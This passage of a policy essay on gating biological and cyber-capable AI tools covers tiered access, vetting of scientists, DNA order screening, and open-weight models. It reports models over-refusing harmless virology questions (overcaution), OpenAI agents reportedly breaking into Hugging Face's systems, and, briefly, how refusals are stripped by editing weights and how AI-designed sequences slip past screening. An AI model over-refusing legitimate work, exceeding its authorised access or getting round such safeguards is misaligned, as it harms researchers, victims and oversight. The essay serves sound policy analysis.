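| 2, low | General model of proteins or genomes from many species, not validated by experiment | Identifiable users with a suitable affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Redesigns a virus commonly used in gene therapy | Identifiable users who also have a reason to need the tool | Identifiable users with a suitable affiliation |
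| 4, high | Trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new experimental data | Identifiable users with a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable users who also have a reason to need the tool |

The checks are modest at the lower levels. A university email address or membership of a relevant group might count as a suitable affiliation. To establish a reason, the developer could check a passport, hold a video call and search for the applicant's publications. To confirm a specific project, it could ask for a grant document or speak to a colleague who knows the plans. Even these checks are lighter than those DNA companies make before filling their riskiest orders.

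The API column is looser because a host can notice unusual use and cut it off. API access may also be fairer, because few scientists have the computers and programming skills to run a large model themselves, so a hosted version with a simple web page can reach more people than a free download. Evo 2 illustrates the gap between the framework and current practice. It resembles the level 2 example, so NTI would have had Arc ask who was downloading the weights.

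These measures depend on developers rating the risk of their own tools, which is partly guesswork. Carter and Butchello say that a good assessment requires knowledge of weapons programmes and of the people who might misuse the tool, which most university groups lack. As a substitute, they offer a list of misuse scenarios and warning signs, such as new experimental data about pathogens or an ability to produce working designs unlike anything in nature. Even with this list, two careful laboratories could rate the same tool differently.

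Academics have career incentives to publish their tools openly. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees objects that these committees have only recently begun to value openly published software, and that most would not give similar credit for a tool with restricted access. Many journals and funders also require authors to release their data and code. Restricting access costs money every year, because someone must pay for the servers and answer applications long after the student who built the tool has left.

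If 2,000 people apply to use a tool each year and a proper check takes three hours, the checks require 6,000 hours of work, or more than three full-time jobs. No ordinary laboratory can spare that much staff time. Carter and Butchello therefore want funders to pay for shared platforms that host many tools and check each user once. These platforms would address the complaint about cost better than the complaint about careers. Journals could help with careers by accepting a hosted tool as adequate publication, provided that reviewers can see the full model.

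### Asking universities to vouch for users

Checking people is attractive partly because designs are hard to check. Nobody can reliably tell from a new protein's sequence whether it will be toxic. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) therefore borrows the "know your customer" rules that banks follow to prevent money laundering.

Under their plan, a scientist would apply for a tool through a university, company or hospital, which would confirm the applicant's identity and purpose. The tool's host would decide which institutions to trust and refuse anyone on government sanctions lists. It would also screen the tool's outputs and look for patterns over time. If a researcher working on influenza vaccines generated sequences resembling influenza proteins, a reviewer would see that they fitted the stated purpose. The reviewer would question the same sequences from someone who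 claimed to study mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. A person would decide whether to suspend access.

Feldman and colleagues think hosts could start immediately, without a new law. They also propose that hosts share a list of excluded users, so that someone expelled from one service could not join another. A mistaken entry on that list could cut an honest scientist off from every important tool in the field, so the case for written reasons and outside appeals is even stronger here than in the cyber programmes.

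Institutional affiliation is also an imperfect sign of good intentions. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, though he died before any trial. Someone in that position would pass every identity check, and only monitoring of his later behaviour might reveal a problem. A hostile government can also give its scientists real affiliations and plausible projects. Vouching by institutions probably works best against lone outsiders, who are also least able to turn a design into a working organism.

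### Chatbots that refuse too little or too much

The developer of a general chatbot cannot ask every user for a grant document. Most people who ask about viruses are students, patients or curious members of the public, so the model's response has to depend on the question. BioTIER, a test from the nonprofit SecureBio, measures how well models distinguish between safe and dangerous questions. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 questions. Of these, 249 concern the most dangerous knowledge, which models should not give to any ordinary user. Another 149 concern research with both good and bad uses, which models should discuss only with verified scientists. The remaining 144 are harmless, though some touch on sensitive subjects.

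Marshall and colleagues asked 52 models each question ten times. The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the risky questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most, but it also refused almost a quarter of the harmless questions, while most other models answered more than 98% of them. The most cautious models' mistakes were concentrated in topics near the boundary between harmless and risky, such as virology and biosafety, which people working against disease need to discuss.

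Greater caution does not always reduce a model's usefulness this much. Between May and July 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 45.5% of the risky questions to refusing 73.5%, while its answers to harmless ones hardly changed. The refusal rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on risky questions fell from 67.2% to 52.3%. Both changes happened without a new model release, so the results of a regulator's single pre-launch test could be badly outdated two months later. The latest scores still vary widely. In November, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reported that Beam, the model it describes, scored 64.6% on the risky questions, the second-best result among 13 models, and 97.2% on the harmless ones.

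BioTIER measures only whether a model gives the requested information, not whether the information is correct or would help anyone in a laboratory. It also uses single, direct questions, so its results are weak evidence of how a model responds to determined users who rephrase a request or try a jailbreak. A low score therefore indicates weak safeguards but doesn't show that a model has made an attack easier.

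One strict model also gives little protection if others are permissive. The most permissive model answered 95.2% of the risky questions, and consulting five more raised the total only to 97.5%. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* argues that even the strongest safeguards offer little practical security while capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. The best open-weight model in the test refused 47.1% of the risky questions.

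The 149 dual-use questions show why developers also need some form of trusted access. They make up 37% of the questions that count towards a high refusal score, so a public chatbot with a perfect score would frustrate a vaccine researcher. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 described a programme that gave vetted customers in life science and biodefence a less restricted version. Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy also allowed for versions with reduced safeguards for trusted users. Deciding who should get access is harder in biology than in the companies' similar tiers for cyber work, because a penetration tester can show written permission from a network's owner, but influenza has no owner who could give a researcher the same kind of permission.

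### Screening orders for DNA

Most laboratories buy their DNA from companies that make it to order. Many of these companies check the customer and compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences. Screening can therefore catch a dangerous design whether it came from a chatbot, an open-source tool or a textbook. But it depends on recognising the sequence, and AI can write new sequences that are less similar to those in the database.

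*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) describes a Microsoft-led test of this weakness, done entirely on computers. The team used open-source design tools to produce altered versions of proteins of concern, and the screening software that DNA companies use could not reliably detect them. The team produced more than 75,000 variants, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*.

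Microsoft's team worked with the software's suppliers on a patch before publishing. After the patch, the tools caught 97% of the sequences that the researchers considered most dangerous, according to GlobalSpec, a trade publication. If each order had an independent 3% chance of escaping detection, someone who ordered 20 variants would have about a 46% chance of getting at least one past the software, but would also have about 19 orders flagged. Screening is therefore much stronger when companies investigate the customers behind suspicious orders and warn one another than when they merely cancel the orders.

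The danger from the missed sequences is uncertain because a computer prediction does not show that a protein would work. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues studied this question in the laboratory using safe stand-ins for the proteins of concern, in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*. In the longer term, a tool might design a harmful protein with no dangerous relative in any database. A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British organisation that gathers expert comment for journalists, called predicting such proteins a significant future challenge.

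Other scientists could not check the study without data that might help someone evade screening, so *Science* agreed to make the article public while restricting access to the sensitive data and methods. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, considers each request and grants access in tiers. This is probably the best working example of gated access in biology, but it covers only one study. A small organisation planning a similar arrangement told NTI it expected to spend staff time on every applicant and money on lawyers.

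### What the law required at the end of 2025

*AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (American Institute of Chemical Engineers, 2025) described sequence screening as voluntary in November 2025. At the end of that year, no general law in the United States, the EU or the UK required every seller of synthetic DNA to screen its orders.

The United States had come closest with a framework that the White House issued in 2024 under President Biden's executive order on AI. It would have required federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screened orders, which put pressure on sellers through their customers but did not cover privately funded buyers. In May 2025, President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The deadline passed in August without a new version. His AI Action Plan, published in July, also called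 for federally funded institutions to use suppliers that screen, so the two administrations agreed on the principle even though the rule's future was unresolved.

The Biotech Act that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 would require companies selling certain sensitive biotechnology products, including synthetic DNA of concern, to screen orders and customers. The European Parliament and the member states had to approve the proposal before it could take effect. The UK had published voluntary screening guidance for sellers and buyers in October 2024.

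A company that voluntarily screens DNA orders pays for software and for staff to investigate alarms, and may lose impatient customers to a rival that doesn't screen. A legal duty to screen would remove that disadvantage within a country, though not against sellers abroad. It would also have to cover benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory make DNA without ordering it. AIChE reports that some companies already sell equipment that can turn an AI-generated design directly into a protein. A government could require the makers of such machines to check their buyers and build screening into the device.

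Of the four kinds of restriction, screening DNA orders probably offers the most benefit relative to the burden it imposes. Legitimate customers already give DNA companies their names and addresses, and most never order anything that gets flagged.

### Vaccine research and scientists in poorer countries

The other gates burden legitimate scientists more. The same data and tools that could help someone worsen a virus also help vaccine designers anticipate how it will change. A refused question may delay a researcher by only a few minutes, but a month's wait for a dataset can matter a great deal during an epidemic. Defenders of gates reply that the restrictions cover a small part of biology. NTI expects few tools to reach the two higher levels, and Bloomfield and colleagues leave most data unrestricted. This is a fair answer for biology as a whole, but it is less reassuring to virologists, because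 the restricted part contains much of their field.

Scientists in poorer countries could lose more, because an institutional email address, a list of publications and a biosafety committee are as much signs of an established, well-funded laboratory as of an honest one. Carter and Butchello report that several experts worried about this bias, particularly against the Global South. One wanted a person rather than software to judge applications, and another wanted free or cheap access for all legitimate users. Feldman and colleagues would let an established institution sponsor an outsider, but the sponsor would risk its own access, so it would have a reason to decline people it does not already know.

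A platform's location also matters. Some experts told NTI that foreign scientists might have difficulty using one run by the US government. Other scientists might hesitate to identify themselves for fear that their research interests would lead to intimidation or funding cuts.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international partnership that funds vaccine development, may offer a way around this. According to Carter and Butchello, it has committed to a broad, equitable access platform for its biological AI tools. A funder like CEPI already knows many of the laboratories it works with, including some in countries where epidemics are most likely to start. Carter and Butchello suggest that such communities could use existing collaborations as evidence of legitimacy, so a small laboratory would not need to be well known. If the platform hosts the tools, the laboratory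 would not need expensive computers either.

CEPI's commitment leaves open whether scientists outside its network would get access. If membership became the main route to access, the platform would favour CEPI's partners instead of rich universities. The platform could reduce that risk by letting national public health institutes vouch for local researchers and by publishing how many applicants it refuses from each region.

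Another objection to restricting access is that many capable tools are already public. Wittmann and colleagues needed only open-source software to get past the screening systems, and new restrictions will not remove the copies people already have. Restricting a new tool therefore makes sense only if it can do something the public ones cannot, for example because it draws on unpublished experiments with dangerous pathogens. For tools already released, DNA screening is the more useful control, because someone with a free copy of the software still has to obtain the DNA.

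## Open-weight models and how long restrictions last

Freely downloadable models also limit what Anthropic and OpenAI can achieve by restricting who uses their models for hacking. On 14 August 2026, the Beijing company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. It warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that only selected security partners could use it for the first two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). After that, Z.ai planned to publish the weights for anyone to download.

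### What a download leaves behind

Anthropic and OpenAI run their classifiers, account checks and monitoring on their own computers, so such protections do not come with published weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, stresses that a developer who publishes weights permanently loses the ability to apply them. The developer can fix a mistake in its next model but not in copies that people have already downloaded.

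A downloaded model trained to refuse dangerous requests will still refuse them, but users can remove this behavior. One method compares the model's internal activity when it refuses with its activity when it complies, then edits the weights to suppress the difference. jyn, a software developer who blogs under that name, reports that a group called DealignAI has published a version of GLM-5.3-flash, a cheaper variant of GLM-5.3, modified in this way. The group claims its version refuses nothing on a standard test of harmful requests. Attackers may not need to edit the weights at all. GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that the security laboratory Irregular gave it, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused requests from AISI's testers, who simply asked again.

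Chip controls can limit how many copies of a model someone runs, but they do little against small models. jyn puts the hardware for GLM-5.3-flash at $5,000 to $15,000 and cites a test in which the model wrote about 20 tokens a second. At that speed, a machine would need 58 days to write the 100 million tokens that AISI allows for one attempt on its simulated company network, though an attempt would take less time than that because many of the tokens are text the model only reads, which is faster. An attacker who wanted to go faster could rent computers instead. AISI estimates that a full attempt costs $46 with Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6.

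### Independent work, copied answers and stolen files

A gated capability can spread even if no one bypasses the access controls, because other developers may reach it themselves. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2, using the same base model. On its model page, *GLM-5.3*, the company attributes every gain to post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, and reports that the new model more than doubles the old one's scores on tests of writing exploits. Z.ai calls this ability "emergent" and says it grew faster than expected. But Axios reports that the company deliberately had the model practise cyber tasks, so Z.ai was probably surprised by how well the practice worked. Since GLM-5.2's weights were already public, another well-equipped group could have tried the same training.

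Developers can catch up faster through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Just Security says that Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American models within months, partly by this method. Gated access makes distillation harder because copiers can collect only the answers the service is set up to give.

In July, the British and American government institutes that test AI models jointly evaluated Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine to measure how far a model gets towards a working exploit. The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training on other models' answers, may be the reason. If those models refuse to write exploits, Kimi K3 would have picked up their general coding skill more readily than their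 attack skill. This is a guess, because outsiders can't see the training data, and GLM-5.3's results a few weeks later suggest that direct practice can fill such a gap quickly.

A thief who copies the weights gets the whole capability at once. Copying the 800-gigabyte model described earlier out of a building would take about 18 hours at 100 megabits a second. If the company capped outgoing traffic from the servers holding its weights at one megabit a second, the transfer would take 74 days, and staff would have a much better chance of noticing it.

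### Measuring the delay

AISI measures how far open models trail closed ones by giving both the same tests, finding the earlier closed model that did about as well, and counting the months between the two release dates. It used 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so it trailed by four months. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

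DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. But on the simulated company network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the frontier. Its lag there was presumably longer than seven months, so AISI's headline range of four to seven months somewhat understates it. AISI treats the long simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. For open models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

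The institute warns against applying these figures beyond cyber capabilities. It also says they do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) got a similar result for hacking. It found that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities were comparable to those of Opus 4.6, but that its overall abilities were comparable to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older than GLM-5.2. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January. Its October 2025 estimate was about three months, so the general lag does not seem to be shrinking as the cyber lag measured by AISI has.

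### Anthropic's forecast against GLM-5.3

In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have "Mythos-class models" within 6 to 12 months. That range began in early December, but in September Anthropic published tests in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to The Straits Times. By that measure, GLM-5.3, which is free to download, had nearly matched Mythos less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

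GLM-5.3 was further behind on other tests. It completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, against 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for Astra, according to figures jyn collected.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, estimated GLM-5.3's lag at around four months, while Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven. The difference matters because four months before August is April, when Mythos Preview appeared, whereas six or seven months before is January or February, before any company had announced such a model.

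Anthropic's forecast therefore looks too long for exploit writing alone, but it may prove about right for sustained attacks. It is also hard to check because Anthropic did not define "Mythos-class" numerically.

### What a few months buy

A delay of this length can be enough for software that updates itself. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

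The repaired code of an open-source program is often public before users receive the update, so attackers can study the fix while those users are still vulnerable. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic had Mythos Preview study 18 Firefox patches, and it built 8 working exploits from them. It also studied 21 patches to the core of Windows, without access to the source code, and built 8 exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

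Suppose attackers get a comparable model after five months. A browser maker that needs one month to fix a flaw and another week to update its users finishes well before then. A water plant is exposed for seven months if its supplier takes three months to fix the flaw and the plant installs the fix only at its annual shutdown, nine months later. Extending the restriction by a month would reduce the exposure to six months, but persuading the plant to shut down in the spring might eliminate it. jyn therefore wants governments to fund and require the installation of fixes.

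Vaccines take longer than most patches, partly because their makers usually have to know which pathogen they are facing. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine was among the fastest ever developed, yet US regulators authorised it eleven months after the company settled on its sequence, which is longer than any of the measured lags above. Producing enough for the world took much longer. Governments could use a delay to build defences that work against many diseases, such as better ventilation and stocks of masks, but these also take years to become widespread.

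Nobody has shown that open-weight models will catch up as quickly in biology as in hacking. The possibility is still worrying because Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, though the model did not cross the company's threshold for novel weapons.

### What open weights make possible

Open weights let a hospital or bank run a model on its own machines without sending the developer any data, including lists of unpatched flaws in its systems. Scientists also need the weights to study how a model works internally, and AISI's transparency team relies on them for some of its safety research.

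No one else can change or withdraw a model that a user has downloaded. Foreign companies that lost access to Claude Fable 5 on a Friday evening in June would have kept a model stored on their own servers. Open models are also usually cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Defenders outside the access programmes have already used open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Cisco has released open-weight models that search code for vulnerabilities, which small firms can use without permission. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos,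 is the real security emergency*, objects that Anthropic's access restrictions kept its best model from defenders just as attackers gained capable agents they could run unobserved. He expects a criminal market in access to such agents. His argument supports giving defenders wider access to Mythos, but it is harder to use in favour of publishing weights, since attackers gained these agents through publication.

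The broadest argument for open weights is that they help prevent a few companies or a government from holding too much power. Just Security expects schools, hospitals and utilities that cannot defend themselves to move to services run by the few companies with early access to the best models. Leicht fears that a government could make its control permanent by using the most advanced AI to monitor and hold back everyone else's. Open weights are a strong protection against such concentrated power because people who already have a capable model do not depend on the goodwill of a company or government.

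### Limits on a few capabilities

Most of these benefits do not depend on a model's ability to attack a power grid or improve a virus. A hospital that wants summaries of its notes, for example, needs neither ability. Advocates of limits can therefore accept the open release of most models and object only to releases that add a serious new danger. They can also point out that wrongly withholding weights is easier to correct than wrongly publishing them, because published weights cannot be taken back.

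Criminals use open models. The security firm CrowdStrike found that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. This does not show that the attacks would have failed with other tools. After the GLM-5.3 announcement, Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, which sells a competing product, warned that open models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports his warning but says the results of other open models suggest the alarm may exceed the threat.

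Sceptics also note that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks and no catastrophe followed its launch, as Epoch AI recounts. But OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 on its own servers, behind filters and account checks, so the lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence about the risks of a model anyone can download.

Limits are easier to justify in biology than in hacking. Millions of organisations have networks to defend, but far fewer people need a model that can make a pathogen more dangerous, although much of the burden would fall on virologists.

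### Between free release and prohibition

Governments could test models before developers publish the weights. At present the results may come too late. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after its release, when no finding could have stopped people from downloading it. Testers would also have to remove the refusals and try additional training, because users will. Even then, they might miss much of what a model can do, given how much capability Z.ai later got from the same base model.

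Another option is to leave hazardous material out of the training data, as the Arc Institute did with Evo 2. In 2025 experiments on biology, fairly small language models that had never seen the dangerous material were hard to retrain on it and lost little of their general ability. A user could still paste the missing documents into a request. The approach is less promising for hacking, because the raw material is ordinary code and GLM-5.3 gained its new attack skills through practice after its main training.

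Developers can also try to build refusals that survive tampering. Researchers have broken many proposed methods with modest further training. Leicht expects users will be able to train out the classifier-style guardrails that satisfied US officials in the case of Fable 5. AISI concludes that no current approach guarantees safety, but several together could meaningfully reduce the risk. A safeguard that cost $100,000 to remove would deter many criminals but not an intelligence service.

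Delayed release is the simplest option. Z.ai used its two-week delay to review security and warn organisations about flaws in their systems, according to Ding and Anderson. Most organisations need longer than two weeks to repair and update their systems. A six-month delay would help much more, but when open models trail by about four months, a developer that waited six might release a model its rivals had already overtaken. Few companies would accept that unless their competitors did too. A more realistic rule might end the delay once the makers of the most widely used software had shipped fixes for the flaws the model found, with a fixed maximum so that one slow supplier could not block release.

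Some Chinese developers have gone further. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Withholding the weights keeps every safeguard in place but gives up the benefits of openness. Releasing a weakened model keeps those benefits, but someone with enough skill and computing power may be able to restore what the developer removed.

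### What Beijing and Washington have proposed

These Chinese companies acted after China's Ministry of Commerce published plans in autumn 2026 to ban the export of AI tools that could attack critical national infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. Ding and Anderson report that the draft could also restrict overseas deployment of language models judged "world-leading". An analyst they quote says Beijing increasingly sees these capabilities as strategic assets, so safety is probably only part of the motive.

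Anyone abroad can download weights from a public website, so a Chinese export ban on a model would in practice stop its developer from publishing the weights. Chinese customers could still use the model through a domestic service. If Beijing adopts the ban and enforces it, open models will probably fall further behind closed ones in hacking ability, and American access restrictions will stay effective for longer, even without an agreement between the two governments. Developers in other countries could still release open models with similar capabilities.

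The US government has proposed less. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models, and The Next Web reported that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models does not cover them. Leicht wrote in the summer that American officials were "flirting with restrictions on open source", but they have not published a plan to ban it.

The pending FRONTIER Act would have little effect on Chinese models. Its threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ to train, less than 6% of the threshold. Congress could instead forbid American websites to host a particular model. jyn thinks this would achieve little, because the files would reappear on file-sharing sites and another lab would soon release an equally capable model. The ban might mainly take the model away from defenders,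 since law-abiding companies would obey it.
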